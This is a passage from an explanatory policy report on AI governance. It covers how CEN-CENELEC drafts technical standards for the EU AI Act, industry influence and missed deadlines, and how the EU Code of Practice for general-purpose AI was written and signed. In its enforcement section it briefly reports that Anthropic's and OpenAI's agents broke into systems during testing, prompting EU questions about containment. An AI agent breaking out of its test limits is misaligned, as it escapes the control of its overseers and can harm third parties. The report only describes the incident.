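The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), so the wording of the result may matter more than it did in Geneva. The civil society coalitions have asked the organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks in advance, give people who don't get a chance to speak another way to contribute,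 and help participants from poorer countries obtain visas. The United States will decide many of those visa applications because the meeting is moving to New York.

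## Who writes the technical standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out what high-risk AI systems must achieve but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. High-risk systems include many of those used in schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. Under Article 9, for example, a company must reduce such a system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", which engineers cannot test for until someone defines the term.

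A standard for software that ranks job applicants could require the seller to compare how often the software rejects equally qualified men and women, and to fix it if the two rates differ by more than five percentage points. A product with a four-point gap would pass under that limit but fail under a three-point limit. The people who choose the limit therefore decide how much unequal treatment the law allows, which is normally a decision for a parliament or a court.

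Standards more often set procedures to follow than limits to meet. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warns in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company could complete every step and still sell a harmful system.

Most companies will probably follow harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance, so an outside inspector may never check whether the standard was too lenient. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them.

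### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private European standards bodies whose members are national organisations such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight. It left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI.

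| Stage | Who can speak | Who can change the text | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Groups that the Commission consults | The Commission | The Commission |
| Working-group draft | Registered experts, with Commission officials as observers | The experts | The experts, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | The working group, when it deals with the comments | National standards bodies, by vote |
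| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Nobody, in substance | National standards bodies |
| Review and citation | Commission officials | The standards bodies, if the Commission finds faults | The Commission |

Experts who want to help draft a standard usually join a national standards body, which often charges a fee, and ask it for a place in a working group. There they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their country. According to Shrishak, a draft often begins as an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as testing for bias can submit it in the first week, and the other experts then spend months amending it.

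Only the national bodies can vote on the draft. Each has a "mirror committee", which follows JTC 21's work and agrees on a position by consensus. The country's delegation must present that position.

Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they explain the Act and comment on drafts but cannot write them or vote. But the drafters have good reason to listen to them, because companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the Act only if the Commission cites it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, such as requirements with the wrong level of detail.

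After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Who employs the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, found 143 people who appeared to be members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society organisations. The group counted companies and consultancies together and concluded that corporate interests held 55 percent of the places.

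The researchers had to search LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list. They added people named in other members' posts and a few from conference biographies. This search probably missed many experts. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 were involved, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reported more than 300 at the committee's meeting that May. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to mention it online, because it can help them win clients.

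Whether industry has a majority also depends on how the consultants are classified. Its share is 55 percent if all 24 count as industry and 38 percent if none do. A consultant might be advising a large developer, a hospital or nobody with an interest in the text, and does not have to disclose publicly who is paying. Some anonymous sources in the study said that large companies hire consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office, but the secrecy makes this claim hard to check.

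By contrast, a survey launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This result may also depend on consultants, since self-employed consultants could reasonably tick "independent". The Commission cited the survey in its reply to the Ombudsman, although in January 2025 it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

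Neither count shows that the largest technology companies have a majority. More than half of the corporate members in the LinkedIn sample worked for European companies, including the medical-equipment maker Philips. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members, or roughly a tenth of everyone identified, worked for American companies. But American companies often sent several people each. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, while most European firms had one.

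The Commission cannot tell from the official records who employs each expert, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed them. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to require disclosure of experts' employers and consultants' clients, balanced membership, and conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such conflict rules would exclude companies that provide AI, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but publishing an expert's employer would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

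The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### Consensus and national votes

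The standards bodies' main defence is that no company can approve a standard by itself, because the experts have to reach consensus and the national bodies then have to vote for the result. A presentation on JTC 21 given to the Council of the EU in 2025 described consensus and the inclusion of different views as crucial to good standards. If Google wanted a weaker rule on data quality, it would have to persuade other experts and then many national committees, each with members who might object.

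The defence is weaker if the same companies sit on many of those committees. A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then realised they all had the same line manager.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must keep to their committee's position, and three delegations are far from a majority when 24 countries attend. But the heads can influence that position before it is settled and choose how hard to argue for it afterwards.

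The national committees that publish their membership are no more balanced than JTC 21. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In the United Kingdom, whose standards body still takes part after Brexit, industry had more than half of the 89 places and civil society had two. France's committee was also more than half industry, with 4 percent from civil society. National voting can stop one company from imposing its preferences, but it is a weaker check when most companies want the same thing, such as fewer binding requirements.

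### Places for small firms, consumers, unions and environmental groups

A 2012 EU regulation gives four interests a right to representation in standard-setting. The EU funds one European organisation to represent each of them. On average, the Commission gives these organisations the following amounts a year, which cover all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Interest | EU funding per year |
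|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

These organisations can join the working groups, speak and propose wording, but they cannot vote, because only national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC. ETUC, as a European confederation, is not part of any national delegation, so to defeat a draft it would have to persuade the delegations one by one or get its member unions to join the national committees. Few national committees seem to have many such members, and the four organisations told the Commission that patchy participation at national level also weakens them at EU level.

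Organisations without a vote can still influence the standards. SBS chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. A chair should be neutral but also judges when the experts have reached consensus, which may matter more for those drafts than one vote at the end. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights and the equality network Equinet, take part without being among the four funded organisations.

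EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage such participation, but it does not limit industry's share the way ANSI's one-third rule does for US safety standards committees.

Taking part takes a lot of time and money, even for those with a right to be there. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, called attending the meetings and collecting her members' comments "a full-time job". Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Someone from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, and then had to work with people who had spent twenty years learning the rules.

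*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says large technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week taking part in standard-setting. That figure is more plausible as a team's combined hours than as one employee's. If a full-time specialist costs €90,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for about four people to cover every industry in Europe, from machinery to AI. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs. The funding may well cover their current work, but it would not necessarily let them attend as many meetings as Microsoft.

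### Whose risk should a company measure?

The committee argued hardest over the meaning of "risk". The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while international standards on AI management address risk to the organisation using them, which can include lost profit.

Suppose a company discovers that its recruitment software wrongly rejects many disabled applicants. Fixing the software would cost €300,000, and the company expects complaints to cost €100,000. The company can decide not to fix the software if it measures only the risk to itself, but the low cost of complaints doesn't make the harm acceptable when it measures the risk to applicants.

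The dispute began with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. CEN and CENELEC have agreements that give priority to international standards that meet European needs. Global companies like international standards because they can use one set of procedures everywhere. A member of both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for quality management. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one.

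Other experts objected that the international standard covered an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected to the standard's idea of risk, which apparently nobody had challenged in the international committee. The experts eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what suited the Act and writing new text for the rest. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. By September 2024, JTC 21 had also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with the international bodies, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

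The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because of how the standard treats risk. In October 2026 it cited EN 18286 instead. The companies that had wanted to use the international standard did not get it, even though one of their employees was editing the European draft.

It is hard to know who deserves the credit. The working papers and minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot see which experts proposed the new wording or whether a consumer group changed any of it. And the objecting experts might have lost if the Commission had been willing to cite the international standard.

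The main standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, also lists a standard on measuring and managing bias, and a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights. A technical report usually gives information instead of requirements, so companies could ignore its advice more easily than a harmonised standard.

### Two missed deadlines

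CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, and then a second one in August 2025. According to the presentation to the Council, the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined were new to drafting. Wider participation may therefore have caused some of the delay, because newcomers such as a charity's lawyer need time to learn how to write a standard.

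Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of delaying on purpose, so that the work would stay with the international bodies. They offered no direct evidence, and a dispute over something as basic as the meaning of risk would have taken a long time anyway. But the delay did benefit companies that make high-risk systems. In May 2026, the EU adopted amendments to the AI Act that postponed the high-risk rules, citing the missing standards as one reason.

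In autumn 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC introduced several measures to speed up the work. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not asked for, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the national bodies had approved it at the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026.

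Several leaders of the standards projects protested within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they objected to giving the drafts to handpicked experts. Committee members also warned of "serious unintended consequences", according to the law firm CMS.

The small drafting group makes sense if the aim is speed, since its members already know the text and can agree on wording quickly. But the most active experts are often those whose employers pay them to attend. A consumer specialist who can manage only one meeting a month may not qualify as active, even if they know exactly what is wrong with a draft. CEN and CENELEC could have reserved a place in the group for someone from one of the four funded organisations without slowing it down much.

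Skipping the formal vote also weakens the national bodies' bargaining position. Under the usual procedure, Austria, for example, could vote yes at the enquiry while asking for a clearer rule on data from children, then vote no at the formal vote if the working group ignored the request. Under the faster procedure, there may be no formal vote, so Austria has to decide at the enquiry whether the lack of a clearer rule justifies voting no.

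The public enquiry stayed open to anyone in a member country, including people who do not belong to a standards body, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for handling comments. If a working group received 600 comments and had five six-hour days to discuss them, it would have three minutes for each. A well-prepared company could send someone to defend every one of its comments, while a charity would often have to rely on its written explanation.

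### The timetable as of December 2026

By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the standards will therefore probably miss the fourth-quarter target. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards, but this total overstates progress because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

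The amendments give the committee more time by postponing the rules. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Companies will want the standards well before the new dates, because they need time to change their products.

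If the standards are still missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which are technical requirements written by its own officials instead of the committee's experts. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this yet. Doing so would reduce the companies' influence, but unions and consumer groups would also lose influence unless the Commission gave them a role comparable to the one they have in the working groups.

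On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed changing the general rules for European standards to speed up standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants clearer deadlines, wider participation by smaller firms and clearer rules on common specifications. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute. Some of these may have no national votes or places for unions or consumers, so the Commission would need to check who sits on their committees before relying on their work.

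## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Until harmonised standards exist for these duties, a company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand people took part in the consultation. Each draft is public, so readers can compare the changes with what companies and civil society asked for.

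The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", those so capable that they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

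The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the work. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), open from 30 July to 25 August, invited model providers, businesses that build products on their models, other industry groups, civil society, academics, independent experts, and rightsholders such as authors. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

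The Commission's announcements list the kinds of participant but not how many people belonged to each. The best available estimate counts organisations instead. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that nearly 400 organisations were involved, about 350 of which were not model providers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the providers, so there were a little over thirty providers, fewer than one in ten of the organisations. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. The complaint would be fair if every organisation had had the same access to the people writing the text.

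The safety chapter had nine chairs and vice-chairs, and transparency and copyright had four. The AI Office chose them from experts who applied. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a mix of genders and countries. This test is stricter than the one for experts on the EU's standards committee, who don't have to disclose publicly who pays them.

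Yoshua Bengio, who had also attended one of the US Senate's private forums, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on testing AI models, chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, two of their six vice-chairs had helped build the UK government's AI safety institute, and others studied AI governance or risk management. Only these independent specialists could therefore draft the code, and everyone else could only advise them.

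### Sixty days for comments

The participants joined one or more of four working groups, which met online after each draft. They could also comment in writing.

| Version | Published | Written comments due | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, including Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
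| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The governance group met to discuss the second draft on 16 January, a day after written comments were due. Its members had to submit their comments before they could hear the chairs explain the text.

The chairs were short of time too. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They published the next draft three weeks after the deadline, so they would have had to get through about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs admitted that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

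Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that a consulting consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies reviewed or summarised written comments for the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and the Centre's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Euronews (2025) reported that in June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management whom they consulted said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. Nobody has shown that the consultants distorted a summary, but a charity had no way to check how they had condensed its ten pages of comments.

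The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. The final text was due by 2 May, but the chairs worked on it privately for 102 days after the last deadline for comments. Participants had 60 days in total to comment on the three drafts.

### Workshops for model providers

Model providers could join the working groups like anyone else, but the chairs also held separate workshops for them during each drafting round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out.

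The European Commission said it held workshops for providers because they are the Code's main addressees, the companies that would have to carry out its measures. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the chairs would ask guiding questions and that nobody could reveal outside the workshop who had said what. The Commission promised high-level minutes to all participants. The chairs openly listed the workshops among the features of the process, and said they were seeking compromises between providers and civil society.

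Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes, and that they could not unmute themselves or write comments in working group meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app, voted for the ones they liked, and reacted to speakers with emojis. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions. About 350 organisations were outside the provider workshops, so most could expect no answer at a given meeting. Important but unpopular questions had little chance of being answered, whereas providers could put the same questions to a chair in person.

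Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before the investigation came out.

Other participants were less critical. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that parts of civil society praised the process as inclusive but struggled with its speed and the technical knowledge it required. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

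The Commission's argument works well for questions about practice. A developer knows whether an outside tester needs two days or two months with a model, and may not want to discuss the model's security in front of competitors and a thousand other participants. The argument is weaker for deciding which harms the Code should cover. A company that would have to test for discrimination can explain what the tests cost, but people who lose jobs or loans because of a biased model have at least as much to say about whether the tests are worth it. The chairs could have met both groups before the first draft, or at least circulated the minutes.

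Access became more unequal near the end. In June 2025, when the working groups had finished, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading US companies. They were campaigning for a stronger text, but the timing they describe matters because a request made in June could change the final version without other participants seeing the change in time to respond.

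### Outside evaluation, from the first draft to the last

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before they deployed a model with systemic risk. The draft did not define "sufficient" or specify who could be an evaluator, and the chairs asked participants for ideas.

The second draft limited the duty to use outside assessors to particular risks. A company needed them for a risk if it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. Suppose a new model is no better than existing models at explaining how to make pathogens, but is much better at breaking into computers. Its developer could assess the biological risk internally but would need outsiders for the cyber risk. If it searched in good faith and found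 nobody qualified, it could assess the cyber risk internally too and explain why.

The chairs also reported that providers said there were too few qualified evaluators, called the requirement onerous and feared it would become a licence to sell, while other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. Everyone wanted to know who would count as qualified, so the second draft listed criteria, including knowledge of the risk, secure handling of information and independence from the company. This is good evidence that participants changed the text, though on a point nobody opposed.

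Companies were still lobbying over the code in the spring of 2025. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes making outside assessment optional and encouraging it only when a model poses additional risks, the company lacks expertise and a qualified assessor is available. The paper argues that the Act lets a company choose internal or external testing and that the science of evaluation is still young.

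LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the third draft's requirement for third-party evaluations as narrower, while the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves. These assessments could both be correct, since the requirement could apply in fewer cases but be harder to avoid when it does apply.

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) still requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own staff. The company does not need them for a risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company looked for evaluators early enough and found none.

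The companies therefore failed to make outside evaluation optional. They had complained about a shortage of evaluators and did get an exception for it, but their written comments may not have caused the exception. The chairs had already asked in the first draft how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". They might have thought of the issue themselves, or heard about it from providers at the October workshop. The missing minutes would help settle which.

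Companies had more success with the conditions for testing after release. The second draft included performance indicators that evaluators should get access within 30 days of a formal request and could publish after a 60-day notice period. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an earlier paper in the same register, objects to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering help and computing power on request. The chairs removed all performance indicators from the third draft, including those unrelated to evaluators, so a wish for a shorter text could explain the change as well as company objections do.

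### Which risks a company must assess

In the first draft, the chairs required companies to assess six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. In the second draft, they reduced the list to five by treating automated research as part of the loss of human oversight. Illegal discrimination stayed on the list, but now only where the model's own tendencies caused it. They put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and environmental damage in a separate group of risks that companies only had to consider.

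Google and Microsoft then asked for illegal discrimination to move to the optional group. They used identical wording in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The chairs made that change in the third draft, which required a company to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

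Civil society groups asked for discrimination to be put back on the list of risks that companies must assess. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that one of its recitals mentions discrimination and privacy. Several organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter to the Commission, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote of their "great concern". The final list still omits discrimination and has four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but each company decides whether it has found one.

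Discrimination survived two drafts as a systemic risk but was dropped from the required list in the third, after Google and Microsoft had asked the EU's governments to remove it. Their lobbying may have caused the change, but the chairs may also have had their own reasons. The companies' identical wording is evidence that they coordinated with each other, but it doesn't show that the chairs listened to them. Under criteria the chairs had published in the second draft, a systemic risk should be specific to highly capable models and possible for a provider to assess. A small, old model can also reject job applicants because of their names, so a chair could have decided without any lobbying that discrimination did not meet the first criterion. The US government was also pressing the EU over its technology rules at the time.

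The companies' requests probably contributed, given the order of events, but the drafts cannot show how much. The companies did not get everything they asked for. The industry paper on the third draft also proposes making manipulation optional, because its effects depend on the product someone builds with a model, but the chairs kept it on the required list.

Some smaller companies disliked the list for another reason. Hugging Face said in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that the list over-represented remote and speculative risks, following some large developers' definitions, and that this excluded smaller organisations. If so, the large developers had influenced the list before the drafting began, by deciding which dangers their own safety policies covered, and a comparison of drafts would not show that influence. The hacks of 2026 have made at least the cyber and control risks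 look less remote than they did in 2024.

### Exemptions for smaller companies

From the first draft onwards, the chairs promised simpler ways for small companies to comply. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers and other technology firms, asked for templates and clearly defined measures for small firms. Its sponsors include Apple, so its comments are an imperfect guide to what small firms want.

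The second draft exempted small and medium-sized companies from seven of its 16 indicators on copyright. A small developer, for example, did not have to document which piracy websites it avoided when it collected data, or offer authors a complaints procedure.

The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, noted that many of these concessions had disappeared from the third draft. This was probably because the chairs had dropped the indicators for everyone, so small companies no longer needed exemptions from them. The chairs also softened several copyright measures for companies of all sizes. For example, a company now had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about a supplier's data, instead of checking whether the data was lawful. Large companies gained more from this than small ones, which had already been exempt from some of the paperwork.

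The third draft included a standard form for describing a model, much as ACT had requested. This is weak evidence that a small-firm lobby influenced the text, because every provider could use the form and the AI Office would also find reports in a single format easier to read.

The appliedAI Institute still expected compliance with the safety rules to take a lot of money and staff. Hugging Face was more positive. It welcomed a passage that took account of small companies' capacity and suggested that the AI Office could support them. The final safety chapter lets small and some medium-sized companies ask the Office for help with certain duties, such as finding evaluators. This help is less certain than an exemption, because it depends on how many staff the Office can spare, but it is safer for the public, because small developers can build dangerous models too.

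### Who signed

The providers could also influence the Code by threatening not to sign it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the exercise would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly.

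By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing, according to a chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. Amazon also signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, as did smaller firms such as Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code in August.

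The results suggest that outside evaluation was not the main obstacle for most developers. Even xAI accepted the chapter that requires it. A non-profit representative had told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted outside evaluation, but this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show its compliance another way, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. Signatories have a clearer way to show compliance, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of it.

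### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

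The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the Commission had a harder case, the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during testing, covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

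Both companies signed the Code, which requires them to address risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. But some lawyers argue that the Act exempts this kind of testing as research. If they are right, better drafting of the Code could not have solved the problem, because its chairs had no power to extend the Act.

The European Commission is also publishing guidance on the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It separates four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and independently checking that they do so. It also gives companies a checklist, which can matter as much as a sentence in the Code because a compliance officer will probably work through the checklist first. Participants who spent months on the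 Code's wording therefore have a reason to keep track of the guidance too.

The third draft provided for a review every two years, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the two years run from the final text, the first review would be due in July 2027. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026. A review would be the obvious time to reconsider how the code treats discrimination, and to ask whether companies had been unable to find outside evaluators or had made little effort to look for them.

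### Did the chairs matter more than the participants?

Most of the evidence suggests that they did. The companies had private workshops, lobbyists and the option of not signing, but the chairs kept a requirement for outside evaluation that the industry wanted to make optional. Some of the same companies agreed to the White House Accord of 2026, which one of them wrote. Under that accord, an evaluator reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the Code sends the results to the AI Office and requires the evaluator to meet published criteria.

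The chairs were only partly responsible for that difference, because the Code was backed by a law. A company that refused to sign the Code still had to comply with the Act, while one that refused to sign the accord had no duties left. The chairs could also draw on existing company practices. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft relied largely on what companies already did or had promised to do, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the final safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice. Perhaps the chairs collected good practices from several companies and required each company to follow them all, which would be a substantial change even if few of the practices were new.

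The thousand participants made a smaller difference, mostly to details. After they commented on the first draft, the chairs defined what counts as a qualified evaluator, clarified how to report serious incidents, and resolved a contradiction about near misses by encouraging companies to report them. Thirteen people working quickly would probably have missed some of these useful corrections. When the participants disagreed with the providers about something important, such as discrimination, having more people did not help them much.

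The same case shows the limits of relying on expert chairs. The nine who wrote the safety chapter knew a lot about testing, risk management and technology policy, but none represented people who face discrimination. An equality organisation among the drafters could have argued for keeping that risk at every chairs' meeting, instead of competing with hundreds of others for one of ten questions. It might still have lost, because the Commission also wanted Google and Microsoft to sign.

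## Arguments for and against wider membership, and the studies that test them

The thousand participants in the EU's Code of Practice corrected many details, but had little success when they disagreed with the model providers about something important. There are still four good reasons to include more parties in AI governance forums: outsiders know things that developers don't, they can check a company's self-interest, people affected by AI have a claim to a say, and smaller rivals need protection from rules that their competitors write. There is a serious objection to each. Researchers have tested some of these claims, mostly on US federal agencies, because the records of agency decisions are much better than those of summits or White House lunches.

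### What outsiders know

Drafters cannot fix a problem they do not know about. For example, a nurse may know that her colleagues stop reading alerts after the first dozen in a shift, which a developer might not learn from testing its model. If the developer helps write a rule and the nurse does not, the rule may require a warning beside every uncertain answer, and the nurses will soon ignore those warnings too.

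The usual objection to wider membership is that most outsiders lack the technical knowledge to write a workable rule. A nurse, for example, may not know how to measure a model's uncertainty, and explaining the subject to her leaves less time for decisions. This is a good reason to have engineers write the tests, but not to exclude her from deciding which harms the tests should detect.

A forum can also create its own shortage of qualified outsiders. A British policy expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed warned that companies can reduce a political question, in which many groups have a stake, to a purely technical one. Few people outside the industry can then contribute.

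### Self-interest and secret information

Suppose a drafting group must decide whether developers should report a serious incident within three days or thirty. A developer's representative may believe that thirty days would allow a better investigation, but her employer would also like to finish a product launch first. Someone who gains nothing from the delay is more likely to ask why the company can't send a short notice within three days and a full report within thirty.

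Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, argue that states want economic growth from AI and may side with the companies that promise it, even though many states would benefit from common rules. They point out that in game theory, adding a player can move a group away from an outcome that is bad for everyone. For example, a consumer group that works in two countries could press both governments to adopt the same rule at once, so that neither fears losing investment to the other. But an extra player changes little if the others can ignore it without consequence.

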